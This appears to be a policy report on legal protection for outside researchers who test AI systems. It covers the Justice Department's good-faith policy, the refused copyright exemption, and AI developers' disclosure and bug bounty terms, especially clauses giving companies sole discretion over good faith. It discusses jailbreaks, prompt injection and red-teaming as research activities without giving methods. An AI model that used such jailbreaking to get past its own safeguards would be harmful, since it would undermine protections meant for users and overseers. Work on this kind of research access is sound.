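# Who decides whether AI research was done in good faith: company discretion, written criteria and independent review

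## Why researchers depend on a company's promise not to sue

Good-faith research on an AI system means testing it to find and fix flaws, in a way meant to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to improve safety or security. Much of this research is done by academics, journalists and independent hackers outside the companies that build the systems. They try to make chatbots and image generators misbehave, then report what they found. Several AI developers promise not to take legal action over research that meets stated conditions, which lawyers call a legal safe harbor. Some of these developers also reserve the right to decide whether a researcher met the conditions, through a sole-discretion clause. How much that clause matters depends on how much legal risk a researcher would face without the promise.

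Researchers are exposed mostly because companies such as OpenAI keep their leading models on their own servers, so anyone who wants to test one needs an account. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) points out that this gives AI developers more control over outside scrutiny than search engines or social media companies have, since a search engine needs no account and many social media posts are public. Researchers can run models with downloadable weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on a private machine, where no company can cut off access. The paper gives this as one reason why so much independent testing concentrated on Meta's open models.

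### Documents that raise or lower the risk

The terms of service are the contract a user accepts when opening an account. The usage policy, also called an acceptable use policy, sets out what a user may ask the system to do. Longpre and colleagues explain that breaching the usage policy also breaches the terms of service. The company can respond by closing the account or suing.

This is a problem for people who test AI models, because their experiments often consist of breaking the usage policy. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) describes a study in which researchers took thirteen "forbidden scenarios" from OpenAI's usage policy, including hate speech, malware and fraud, and tried adversarial prompts on each, which can't be done without violating the policy.

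A vulnerability disclosure policy, by contrast, gives outsiders rules for finding and reporting flaws in a company's systems, and it usually includes a legal safe harbor. A bug bounty is a programme that pays for such reports, with its own rules on which systems and flaws qualify. Both came out of computer security, and their scope still reflects that. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, company disclosure policies generally leave out non-security problems.

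Security research looks for flaws that let someone enter or damage a computer system or take its data. Safety research looks for harmful or unwanted behaviour by the AI model itself, including output that the company's usage policy forbids, such as sexual images of real people, discriminatory answers or instructions for fraud. Both rely on red teaming, which means testing a system as an adversary would. The two can overlap, as when a prompt makes an assistant hand over another customer's files, which is both a security flaw and an unwanted behaviour. But a chatbot that gives worse housing advice to people of one race has a flaw that involves no break-in, and most of the protection that US law offers well-meaning hackers is designed for cases that involve one.

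### Three claims a company could bring

A company's promise not to sue covers only civil claims, in which the company could win money or a court order to stop the research. The government decides whether to bring criminal charges, which can lead to prison.

Breach of contract is the simplest claim, and it is purely civil. The company has to show that the researcher accepted the terms and broke them. To recover more than a token sum, it also has to show that it lost something as a result. A few thousand hostile prompts may cause little measurable loss, but defending the suit would still be very expensive for a doctoral student or a small nonprofit.

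The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 forbids accessing a computer without authorization or going beyond the access one has. It carries both criminal and civil penalties (Kaufman & Canoles, *Department of Justice Updates Criminal Enforcement Policy for CFAA Violations*). A private plaintiff typically has to show at least $5,000 of loss within a year. The Supreme Court narrowed the act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), which involved a police sergeant who used a valid login to look up a licence plate for money. The Court held that people do not exceed authorized access by misusing information they are entitled to reach. By that reasoning, a researcher who types forbidden prompts into a valid account has a decent defence. But the Court did not decide whether contract terms alone can put part of a computer off limits, and the defence gets weaker once the company has withdrawn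 its permission.

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical measures, such as DVD encryption, that control access to copyrighted works. An AI system contains copyrighted software, so a company could try to argue that its input filters, rate limits or account checks are such measures. Violators can be sued, and they can be prosecuted if they acted willfully and for commercial advantage or private financial gain. Most academic work does not meet those conditions for prosecution.

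Google sued SerpApi, a company that scrapes Google's search results, under section 1201. A judge dismissed the suit but left Google free to refile, as Techdirt's *dmca 1201* page reported in July 2026. The case is weak evidence of how Google would treat a researcher, because SerpApi is a commercial scraper.

It is harder to establish how often any of this happens to people who test AI. Longpre and colleagues report that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning, justification or a chance to appeal. They also report that AI researchers fear lawsuits, but the actual legal threats they cite involved computer security and social media research. Based on informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues, they say this fear leads some researchers to delay work, choose less sensitive problems or share results only with close contacts.

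### The Justice Department's 2022 policy

Researchers have had some written reassurance about criminal charges since May 19, 2022, when the Department of Justice directed for the first time that good-faith security research should not be charged under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Morrison Foerster's *Justice Department Revises Cyber Crime Charging Policy to Shield Good-Faith Security Research* describes this as the formal adoption of a position the department had long held informally. The policy's four-part definition has become the usual starting point for what good faith means.

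- Purpose: the person accesses a computer "solely" for good-faith testing, investigation or correction of a flaw. A researcher who also wants to sell the data has a second purpose and falls outside. (The definition of good faith contains the words "good-faith", so this part is somewhat circular.)
- Object: the flaw is "a security flaw or vulnerability".
- Manner: the person works in a way "designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public". The test is how the researcher planned and ran the work, so an accident does not automatically disqualify it.
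- Use of the results: the information serves "primarily" to promote security or safety. This is looser than "solely", and it leaves room for a researcher who also gains a publication or a bounty payment.

Federal prosecutors apply these tests themselves under the revised Justice Manual, the Justice Department's handbook for its lawyers. They should not pursue a case if the available evidence shows that the conduct was good-faith security research and that the person intended it to be, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ's Revised Prosecutorial Guidelines* (2022).

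Legal experts who spoke to Krebs on Security (2022) still advised researchers to be careful, because a defendant cannot use the Justice Department's guidelines as a defence in court. The guidelines also do not bind state prosecutors, who have their own computer crime laws. Nor does the policy affect civil claims under the act, as Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* stresses, so an AI company could sue a researcher in June 2022 just as it could in April.

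The second part of the definition causes the most trouble for AI because it requires the researcher to be looking for a security flaw, and a model's tendency to produce racist text is not obviously one. The policy mentions "safety" only when it describes what the results are for. Longpre and colleagues proposed extending the definition to cover any unwanted behaviour that a usage policy normally disallows, but prosecutors have no duty to follow that proposal.

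The department has shown interest in closing the gap. In April 2024 the head of its computer crime section wrote to the Copyright Office to stress the value of research into the trustworthiness and safety of AI. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy later reported that the department was exploring protection under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for people who disclose AI flaws. There is little sign that a finished policy followed. In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties for others, published a voluntary framework for good-faith AI research. According to Johnson (2026), in *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*, the framework was meant to give legal clarity to outside researchers, including those who study safety. Researchers would have much less need for it if federal prosecutors had already extended the 2022 definition.

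State legislatures have not filled the gap either. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) found that all ten frontier AI bills it examined regulate developers, and none contains a safe harbor for security research done with an AI model's help. Researchers who use AI as a tool face a related but different problem, though the omission suggests that lawmakers have paid researchers little attention.

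### The copyright exemption that researchers did not get

Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt certain kinds of use from Section 1201's ban on bypassing technical protections, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. One existing exemption covers good-faith security research, which it defines in words very close to the Justice Department's. In the round that ended in October 2024, AI researchers asked for an exemption for their own work.

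Jonathan Weiss filed the petition, seeking permission to bypass access controls on generative AI models to study bias. He took no part in the hearings. HackerOne, the Hacking Policy Council (an industry group on security research law), OpenPolicy and a team of academics asked for a wider exemption covering "trustworthiness" research, meaning work on bias, discrimination, infringement and other harmful output. They argued that the existing security exemption might not cover such work. An app industry association, the bodies that license the copy protection on DVDs and Blu-ray discs, and a coalition of entertainment companies opposed them. The disc licensors worried that an exemption for anything containing AI would end up covering disc players.

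The Register recommended refusing the exemption, and the Librarian refused it. The U.S. Copyright Office called the research socially important and thought it likely to be noninfringing. But petitioners must show that section 1201 is what hinders their work, and the Register concluded that it was not. The researchers' evidence concerned closed accounts, rate limits and terms of service on systems that companies host themselves, all of which an exemption would have left in place. A lawyer for the entertainment coalition had said at the hearing that "the Office can't immunize researchers from terms of service violations and contract liability."

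The Register also doubted that the usual methods of AI testing violate section 1201. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy interprets the Office's position as placing three methods outside the ban: using jailbreak prompts to get past a model's guardrails, opening a new account after a suspension, and getting around rate limits. The Center wrote its post on behalf of the Hacking Policy Council, which had asked for this clarification, so its interpretation may be optimistic. A researcher could still cite it in reply to a threatening letter. It is weaker than an exemption because a court could disagree with the Office, and it doesn't help a safety researcher who has to break encryption.

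The Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, which advises the Register on these petitions, disagreed with the outcome, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. The Register suggested that Congress might wish to act, and invited researchers to return in the next round with evidence that section 1201 itself was hindering them.

That round is now under way. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) gives August 24, 2026 as the deadline for petitions. On October 28 the Office announced that it intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for medical device repair, and that it had sorted the remaining requests into ten classes. Gayed (2026), in *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One*, reports that the security research exemption is among those it intends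 to renew. It is less clear whether the Office is again considering an exemption for AI research. Gayed names classes including captioning, disc playback, smart TVs, video games and repair, and none for AI research, but the list is partial and comes from a newsletter for investors. First comments are due on December 7, 2026, and any new exemption would run from October 2027. A successful petition would therefore change nothing for most of another year, and even then it would not affect contract claims.

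### What a promise can do

A company's permission can protect researchers from claims that the government's measures leave open. If a developer declares that research within its disclosure policy is authorized, it gives up most of its case under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which depends on a lack of authorization. If it also waives the terms of service where they conflict with the policy, it gives up the contract claim too. The U.S. Copyright Office similarly observed that a researcher who has the operator's authorization would not need an exemption from section 1201.

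The promise binds only the company that makes it. A third party whose data turns up in a test can still sue, and a prosecutor can still bring charges, although there would be little basis for charges if the system's owner had agreed to the test. But for researchers who study bias or harmful output, the promise is most of the legal protection they have. A safe harbor that covers only "security vulnerabilities" gives them almost no added protection, and one that depends on the company's later opinion of their motives may not give them much more.

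## What developers' policies count as good faith

Anthropic defines good faith through a list of conditions that it has changed little since its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of February 14, 2025. On May 7, 2026, Anthropic closed its disclosure programme on HackerOne and sent researchers to its bug bounty on the same site. The bounty's rules repeat most of the 2025 text, but Anthropic still lists the 2025 page as its policy in the security contact file on its website, so a cautious researcher has to satisfy both versions.

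In both the 2025 and 2026 versions of its policy, Anthropic reserves "final and sole discretion for whether you are acting in good faith". It also says it will "generally presume" good faith in anyone who follows the policy and agrees to the listed conditions (eleven in 2025, ten in 2026). The list shows how Anthropic expects to use its discretion but does not bind the company. Researchers have nothing else to plan around, so the wording of each condition matters.

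### Anthropic's conditions

Anthropic's first condition is that the researcher must be testing for the "sole purpose" of finding a potential vulnerability and reporting it to Anthropic. Anthropic can't mean this literally, because in the same rules it says that it "fully support[s]" researchers' right to disclose what they find. A literal reading would also exclude almost everyone who does the work, since a doctoral student also wants a publication and a bounty hunter wants the money that Anthropic offers. The sensible reading is that publishing is something a researcher does with a finding afterwards, not a purpose of the test. But a researcher who designed the whole study around a conference paper would struggle to fit that reading. The Justice Department's 2022 definition is easier to meet because it does not require a report to the company.

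Anthropic requires researchers to avoid damaging its systems, disrupting customers or compromising anyone's privacy. Its example of disruption is using tools that "generate substantial amounts of traffic", but it gives no figure, so someone who runs an automated test overnight could breach the condition without knowing it. The wording, "you will avoid causing any harm", is stricter about accidents than the Justice Department's test. The safe harbor paragraph refers to a "good-faith effort" to follow the policy, so Anthropic would probably forgive some mistakes, but it doesn't specify which.

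A researcher who finds a flaw may exploit it only as far as is "minimally required to reasonably prove" that it exists. This rule bars someone who has found a way into a customer database from browsing it. It is harder to apply when the company also wants to know how serious the flaw is, because an honest researcher may then need to do more than prove that it exists. Anthropic, for example, lets researchers chain several flaws together in one report to demonstrate impact, and it treats some flaws in its code repositories as minor unless the researcher can show that they reach a core system.

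The rules on data have a similar problem. Researchers must not look at other people's communications or data except by accident, and they must report any accidental access. They also must not download or retain "any data that you collect", which, read literally, includes their own test logs. Yet Anthropic asks for reports detailed enough to reproduce the flaw, and the 2025 page lists screenshots and screen recordings among the material researchers should be ready to supply. A researcher who followed the retention rule literally could not file such a report. Anthropic presumably means customers' data, but a researcher who keeps ordinary lab records has to trust that it does. A separate condition forbids researchers from attacking any account but their own, with no exception for a colleague who has agreed to be the target.

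Under Anthropic's 2025 conditions, researchers may not reveal even the existence of a flaw to "a third party or to the public" until they have "prior written notice" from Anthropic. In a note to the same item, Anthropic supports their right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing. The rule and the note are compatible if Anthropic answers promptly, but it sets itself no deadline for giving permission. It promises to acknowledge a report within three business days and to make its best efforts to keep the researcher informed, but neither of these gives permission to publish. A co-author or a university ethics board is also a third party, so an academic could break the rule by telling either of them about the flaw before starting the paper.

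In May 2026 Anthropic moved this rule from the list of good-faith conditions to a separate section on disclosure. The policy now asks researchers to "please" not disclose a flaw until they have written confirmation. The wording is softer, but the effect is probably about the same, because Anthropic presumes good faith only in people who follow the whole policy, and its safe harbor covers only those who disclose flaws as the policy requires. Both versions explicitly allow researchers to report similar flaws to other companies at any time.

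Anthropic also forbids researchers to demand payment as a condition of disclosure or to threaten irresponsible disclosure, and it requires reports to be unconditional. These rules are harder to apply to a publication deadline than to extortion. Longpre and colleagues say that flaws are usually kept confidential for 90 days after the report. A researcher who writes "I will publish on March 1 whether or not you have fixed this" has not asked for money, but a company lawyer could still call the message a threat.

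Anthropic's requirement that researchers comply with all applicable laws "at all times" partly undercuts its promise to them. If the work was clearly lawful under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, researchers hardly needed protection from that act, and if it was arguably unlawful, they may have failed the condition. Anthropic could solve this problem by declaring the research authorized, but it has not done so. The promise protects researchers more against contract claims, since breaking a contract does not normally break a law.

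Some of the remaining conditions have little to do with good faith. Researchers must not be on a US sanctions list or live in a country under US sanctions, so a careful student in Tehran is excluded regardless of motive. The bounty rules also require researchers to create their test accounts with a HackerOne email address and add their HackerOne username to their requests. This helps Anthropic tell testers from attackers, but someone who finds a flaw by chance while using an ordinary account will not have done it. Anthropic can change these conditions at any time. The old rules still cover flaws reported before a change, but not unfinished studies.

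### Model behaviour falls outside the promise

All of these conditions apply to security research. In 2025 Anthropic excluded "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models" from its disclosure policy, along with problems in what the models write. In 2026 it excluded jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations from its bug bounty. A researcher who tests whether Claude gives worse housing advice to people of one race could therefore meet every condition and still have no promise from Anthropic not to sue.

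Anthropic provides an email address for reporting jailbreaks and other safety issues, and asks for enough detail to replicate them. To supply that detail, a researcher must already have done the forbidden testing. Anthropic does not promise legal protection to people who send these reports, although suing them would look bad.

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers a second route for a small part of this work. It pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, a technique that works across a wide range of harmful questions. Researchers apply, and those Anthropic accepts get free access to a test version of its latest model and a set of questions about biological threats. Anthropic pays only if the jailbreak reveals "substantial amounts of harmful information", which it judges by its "sole criteria and discretion". The requirement to reveal harmful information is nearly the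 reverse of the security rule that researchers should stop once they have proved that a flaw exists.

Participants also sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may say that they took part, but they need Anthropic's express consent to reveal any jailbreak, even one that the company has fixed. So the people with the clearest permission to attack the model give up the freedom to publish that Anthropic supports for security researchers. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a working method for extracting weapons information could do great harm and may be hard to block. That reason is weaker for jailbreaks that no longer work. The programme covers only biology, so it doesn't help people who study bias, fraud or sexual images.

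### How other developers draw the line

OpenAI separates the research it pays for from the research it protects, while Anthropic's policy joins the two. In the 2024 version of its security bounty rules, OpenAI refused to reward jailbreaks because model safety issues are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and usually need broader research. Yet it also promised a safe harbor for "model issues research" that follows the policy. The difficulty of pricing and fixing a jailbreak is a reason not to pay for it, but not much of a reason to keep the right to sue the person who reports it.

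OpenAI defines good faith through ten rules meant to "distinguish between good-faith hacking and malicious attacks". Many of them resemble Anthropic's. Researchers must respect privacy, avoid disruption and use only their own accounts unless OpenAI authorizes otherwise. If a flaw exposes other people's data, they must stop, report it and delete their copies, which is clearer than Anthropic's ban on keeping any data. OpenAI has no sole-purpose test. It also states that researchers "are authorized" to test in compliance with the policy, and that the policy takes precedence where it conflicts with other agreements. The precedence rule seems to waive the usage policy where the two conflict, though OpenAI does not say so for any particular kind of forbidden prompt.

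Researchers must keep a flaw confidential until OpenAI's security team permits disclosure, which the team "aims" to do within 90 days. A target date is better than none, but researchers still have no right to publish if the team misses it. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported the same target when the programme opened. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, told Culafi of TechTarget that the secrecy requirement was "shortsighted", because the public should hear about serious flaws that OpenAI chooses not to fix. OpenAI keeps more freedom for itself when it finds a flaw in someone else's software. In its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, it commits to respecting other organisations' disclosure processes "subject to exceptions".

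These rules take some effort to find. On its help pages, OpenAI tells researchers to read its disclosure policy to learn how to request authorization and which tests are in scope. But in that policy, the *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy*, updated on November 20, 2025, OpenAI says it values hackers "acting in good faith" and refers them to the bug bounty page for the rules.

The newest programme extends a little further into safety. On March 25, 2026, OpenAI launched a Safety Bug Bounty for problems that could cause real harm but are not security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). It covers AI agents that take harmful actions, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, and ways of evading account restrictions. It also covers prompt injection, in which an attacker's text takes control of another person's AI agent, if the attack works at least half the time. Jailbreaks remain out of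 scope, except in occasional private campaigns on subjects such as biological risk.

OpenAI will consider other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a discrete fix. A prompt that makes an agent leak someone's email could meet both tests. Discriminatory advice could harm a user but may have no discrete fix. So the programme mostly covers the safety problems most like security bugs. OpenAI made no legal promise in the announcement, so many safety researchers are left relying on the sentence about "model issues research" in the older security rules. They should check that it is still there before they start.

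Google's approach depends more on informal assurances. Brown and Jaycox (2024), in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, wrote that Google asks for reasonable notice before publication but buys "bugs, not silence". A researcher who publishes too early loses the reward, but Google does not try to control which flaws people disclose. Brown and Jaycox said the programme excludes jailbreaks because they usually affect only the user's own session, it is hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same, and there may be infinitely many. They said Google still planned to fund selected researchers to study them.

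Google's usage policy for generative AI also has an exception for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes. This could be very useful to safety researchers because it applies to the rule they are most likely to break. But Brown and Jaycox described it only as letting journalists, academics and security researchers report flaws through product feedback buttons, and did not explain who decides whether a test is scientific. Google later created a separate reward programme for AI, and its managers admitted that "the scope of AI rewards wasn't always clear", according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*.

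Meta's policy used the same sole-discretion wording as Anthropic's when *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) reviewed it. Longpre and colleagues found that Meta's protection covered one kind of research on the model itself, attempts to extract training data from Llama 2. Such extraction is a privacy problem, and Meta did not extend the protection to research on harmful or biased output.

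Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models for businesses, allowed "intentional stress testing" and adversarial attacks in its usage policy, as long as researchers reported any forbidden output immediately and used it only to document the attack responsibly. The policy covered safety research directly, but Cohere made no explicit promise about legal action. An honest researcher who used the harmful outputs to train a better filter could also violate the last condition.

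Microsoft's most instructive text is the policy of its subsidiary GitHub, which hosts software code. GitHub promises not to take legal action over "accidental or good faith violations of this policy". It therefore also protects people who try to follow its policy but break it by mistake, whereas Anthropic protects those who follow its conditions. GitHub treats research consistent with the policy as authorized under the computer crime and copyright laws, and grants a limited exemption from its site rules. The promise is for security research, so it would do little for someone studying bias in an AI assistant, but most of its wording would work equally well for safety research.

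xAI, which now publishes its usage policy under the name SpaceXSI, gives outside researchers the least. In the version effective August 14, 2026, SpaceXSI bans "jailbreaking, adversarial prompting, or prompt injection" and forbids users to get around its safeguards unless they belong to an official red team or have "official written consent". An earlier version accepted the company's "official blessing", as xAI put it, which was vaguer but perhaps easier to get. Earlier business terms went further still. In xAI's *Terms of Service* the company prohibited tools that probe, scan or even benchmark its services.

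xAI has nonetheless invited reports of the testing it forbids. In a security notice valid until June 7, 2026, it gave an address for reporting jailbreaks and prompt injection and offered up to $20,000 for ordinary security flaws. It told bounty hunters that they took part at their own risk, capped its liability to them at $200, and included no promise in the notice not to sue.

| Developer and date of text | Definition of good faith | Who decides | Safety research covered? | Usage-policy limits waived? |
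|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 7, 2026 | Sole purpose of finding and reporting flaws, plus nine other conditions | Anthropic, at its sole discretion | No; separate programme for jailbreaks on biology | No |
| OpenAI, security bounty, 2024 | Ten rules of engagement | The rules name nobody | Yes, as "model issues research" | Partly; the bounty rules prevail in a conflict |
| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty, March 25, 2026 | None in the announcement | OpenAI decides which reports qualify | Some, for rewards; jailbreaks excluded | Not in the announcement |
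| Google, as Brown and Jaycox described it in December 2024 | None; reasonable notice before publication | Not stated | Jailbreaks excluded from rewards | Partly; exception for scientific and educational use |
| Meta, as Klyman and colleagues quoted it in February 2025 | Acting in good faith and in accordance with the policy | Meta, at its sole discretion | No | Not stated |
| Cohere, as Klyman and colleagues quoted it in February 2025 | None; report forbidden output and use it only as documentation | Not stated | Yes, but with no explicit legal promise | Yes, for stress tests |
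| GitHub (Microsoft), undated | Research consistent with the policy; accidental breaches forgiven | The promise names nobody | No | Partly; limited exemption from site rules |
| SpaceXSI (xAI), August 14, 2026 | None | The company, through written consent | Only with consent | Only with consent |

Meta's and Cohere's terms may have changed since February 2025, and a company can make an exception in its usage policy without promising not to sue. Still, the developers' terms differ enough to suggest that they have a choice about what to protect. OpenAI offered some protection for model research while running a bug bounty that excluded jailbreaks, so the practical problems of a bounty can't fully explain why Anthropic doesn't offer such protection.

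### The 2024 survey of seven developers

Much of the pressure for broader promises came from Longpre and colleagues, who compared seven developers' policies in March 2024. They gave full, partial or no credit for several kinds of openness, including deeper access to the model, a programme for outside researchers and a legal safe harbor. To get full credit for its safe harbor, a developer had to cover more than security research, and none of the seven did.

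They also checked whether each company described how it caught violations of its usage policy, told users why it had blocked a prompt, and let users appeal.

| Developer and system | Legal safe harbor | Describes enforcement | Gives reasons | Offers appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | Partial | Yes | No | Yes |
| Google, Gemini | No | No | Partial | No |
| Anthropic, Claude 2 | Partial | Yes | No | No |
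| Inflection, Inflection-1 | No | No | Partial | Yes |
| Meta, Llama 2 | Partial | No | No | No |
| Midjourney, version 6 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere, Command | No, but stress tests allowed | No | No | No |

No company did well in all four columns. OpenAI and Anthropic explained how they looked for violations but did not give users a meaningful reason when they acted on them. Google and Inflection gave some explanation, but not the specific reason a prompt broke the rules. Midjourney offered an appeal but disclosed little about its enforcement process, so a researcher appealing a decision would have had to guess what to argue.

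The survey has some weaknesses. Longpre and colleagues were campaigning for a safe harbor when they conducted it, and they scored published documents, which may be stricter or looser than what a company does. They observed that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax. They also named Google in the main text among companies with bug bounties "and even safe harbors" but scored it as having no safe harbor. This inconsistency does not affect the finding that no company fully protected safety research, since Google's policy would not have earned full credit either way.

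OpenAI saw an early draft of the survey and, in late January 2024, before the survey came out, extended its safe harbor to research on model vulnerabilities. This is good evidence that a developer can broaden its promise quickly when it wants to. Klyman and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the survey, later described the change as protecting "model issues research" and, in limited cases, academic research on model safety. OpenAI's own wording is a little more generous, because "very limited cases" refers to when it may pay for academic research and does not restrict the legal protection for model issues research.

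Progress at the other companies has been uneven. Anthropic opened its bounty for universal jailbreaks after the survey appeared and now publishes some enforcement figures. Its *System Trust and Reporting* reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, but does not show how many belonged to researchers. Anthropic also kept the sole-discretion clause that Longpre and colleagues had criticised. Google expanded its AI rewards. Meta still had its sole-discretion clause in February 2025, and Cohere still allowed stress testing without a legal promise.

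*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) provides a partial update. It scored thirteen developers, not including Inflection or Cohere, on a hundred measures of openness, several of them new. Midjourney and xAI came last with 14 points each. One new measure is whether a developer discloses its policy on legal action against outside evaluators who do good-faith research. Developers earn the point for disclosing the policy, so in principle even a very unfriendly policy could earn it.

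The index is less helpful on enforcement. Wan and colleagues dropped the earlier measures of whether companies justify their decisions and hear appeals, and instead measured how often companies enforce their rules and how those rules vary by region. Anthropic's count of banned accounts is the kind of disclosure the new measures encourage, but the old measures would be more useful to a researcher whose account was suspended.

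## How a sole-discretion clause weakens the promise

When a developer promises not to sue good-faith researchers, it makes the first decision about who qualifies, because nobody else can file its lawsuits. With a sole-discretion clause, the company tries to make that decision final. A judge hearing a dispute would otherwise examine what the researcher did, but the clause lets the company argue that the judge should consider only what the company decided. Courts may not fully accept that argument, but researchers have to choose whether to start testing long before any court hears the case.

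### Three decisions that Anthropic keeps

Anthropic reserves this kind of discretion at three important points in both its 2025 disclosure policy and its May 2026 bounty rules. One is the sentence giving it "final and sole discretion" over whether researchers are acting in good faith and whether they are following the policy. Good faith is largely about motive, which only the researcher knows directly, while compliance is mostly a matter of fact, such as whether the researcher attacked someone else's account. Anthropic could have reserved only the judgement of motive and left the facts open to dispute.

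Anthropic also decides, "at our sole discretion", whether a reported vulnerability exists. This power is the easiest to defend, because the company knows its own systems and must be able to reject false alarms, including unchecked AI-written reports. But its promise to confirm and fix a flaw applies only if it agrees that the flaw is real. In 2025 Anthropic also promised to "collaborate expeditiously" with researchers on publishing their findings, but the 2026 rules omit that promise.

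If Anthropic decides that a reported flaw does not exist, the researcher could find it harder to publish. Anthropic asks researchers not to disclose "a discovered vulnerability" without its confirmation, and it is unclear whether they may freely write about something that Anthropic says is not a vulnerability. Under the default rule for programmes on HackerOne's site, set out in its *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards* (version of July 27, 2026), a report on a resolved flaw becomes public within 30 days if neither side objects. If the company closed the report for another reason, such as "not applicable", both sides have to agree to publication. Under that rule, a researcher who thinks Anthropic wrongly dismissed a real flaw would need Anthropic's consent to publish the report and show why the dismissal was wrong.

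The last of the three decisions is who qualifies for the safe harbor. Anthropic will not take legal action against people who "in our sole determination" make a good-faith effort to research and disclose flaws as it requires. This standard is lenient because it requires only an effort, but Anthropic again decides whether someone has made enough of one.

Researchers may have had a firmer promise under the disclosure programme Anthropic closed in May 2026, which carried the Gold Standard Safe Harbor, according to HackerOne's records. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* describes this as a long-standing framework for authorizing good-faith security research. Anthropic kept its sole-discretion clause in the same programme, so the two promises did not quite match. The safe harbor field is blank in the record for the current bounty. That may be an oversight, but researchers shouldn't assume that the standard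 statement still applies.

### What the presumption of good faith adds

Anthropic's softer statement that it will "generally presume" good faith in people who follow the policy has some value. Compliant researchers don't have to start by proving that their motives were pure. Anthropic's staff will probably apply the presumption in ordinary cases, and the company would look bad if it publicly departed from it. A researcher's lawyer could also quote it in reply to a threatening letter.

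This presumption is much weaker than one in a courtroom, though. In court, a presumption usually forces the other side to produce evidence and persuade a judge, whereas Anthropic would only have to persuade itself. The word "generally" also leaves room for exceptions, and Anthropic does not say what they are or what evidence would justify one. It also does not promise to tell researchers that it has doubts about them, listen to their answer or give reasons for its decision.

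The bigger limitation is that Anthropic also decides who has followed the policy and therefore gets the presumption. This makes the presumption most useful to someone who clearly kept every rule and whose motive is the only thing in doubt. It does little for someone who may have broken a rule for an understandable reason, and disputes of that kind are probably more common.

### A report that gets no answer

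A hypothetical doctoral student who wants to test Anthropic's website under the May 2026 rules can read every condition and save a dated copy before starting. But the student can't know how Anthropic would interpret "sole purpose" when the work is also part of a thesis. Anthropic gives an email address for such questions but does not promise to be bound by its answers.

Asking companies for permission first has not always worked well. *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research* (Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which four security researchers asked 75 makers of consumer electronics and software for permission to test a product. Fifteen companies agreed, five refused, and more than half never replied. Most of those that agreed wanted advance warning of the results, and four wanted editorial control over the report.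 After the team removed requests that it could not properly follow up, the academics had permission from 13 of 33 companies, and the independent researchers from 2 of 20. The study did not cover AI, and attitudes have changed since 2017, but it suggests that a student with a university address has a better chance of an answer than a hobbyist does.

On June 1 the student finds a flaw that exposes other customers' file names, stops, and reports it. Anthropic does not acknowledge the report within its promised target of three business days, and the student can't tell whether someone is working on the flaw or nobody has opened the report. Anthropic attaches no consequence to missing the target, so the student must still stay silent.

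Anthropic gives itself more options when it is the one waiting for a reply. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers flaws that its AI finds in other people's software. From January 1, 2027, if a maintainer does not respond within 15 days, Anthropic will aim to take the problem to an outside coordinator and to publish when the deadline runs out. That deadline will normally be 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others. If the student took the June report to an outside coordinator without permission, that would be disclosure to a third party, which Anthropic asks researchers to avoid.

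The difference is partly justified. People who run vulnerable software on their own machines can protect themselves once they hear about a flaw, while customers of a hosted service mostly have to wait for the company to fix it. Publication therefore helps Anthropic's customers less and may help attackers just as much. That would support a longer deadline, but Anthropic sets no deadline at all.

The student hears nothing all summer and publishes on August 30, day 90. There is a respectable reason for choosing that day, since Trail of Bits' *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* gives vendors 90 days to produce a patch, and until the end of 2026 Anthropic's deadline for other people's software is also 90 days. But a careful reader would know that day 90 is too early under the rules that apply here. Anthropic wants written confirmation before publication. HackerOne allows publication without a reply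 only as a "last resort", when a company has ignored a formal request for disclosure for 180 days despite regular reminders, and only if the company's own policy doesn't prohibit it. Researchers can make that request only after the company has closed the report, and a company that ignores a report may never close it.

On August 30 the student can't know whether Anthropic will insist on the wording of its policy after failing to answer. In September Anthropic reviews what happened. The student tested narrowly, reported at once, asked for no money and waited three months, and Anthropic could reasonably call that a good-faith effort. It could also decide that the student broke the disclosure rule, so that neither the presumption nor the safe harbor applies. Either decision would be consistent with the policy, and the student learns which one Anthropic made only when it is too late to act differently.

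A neutral decision-maker might also rule against the student, who did break a written rule. But much of the dispute is about Anthropic's failure to answer. Anthropic would be deciding how far that failure excuses the student, and unlike a neutral decision-maker, it has a stake in whether its security team looks careless.

### The risk in money

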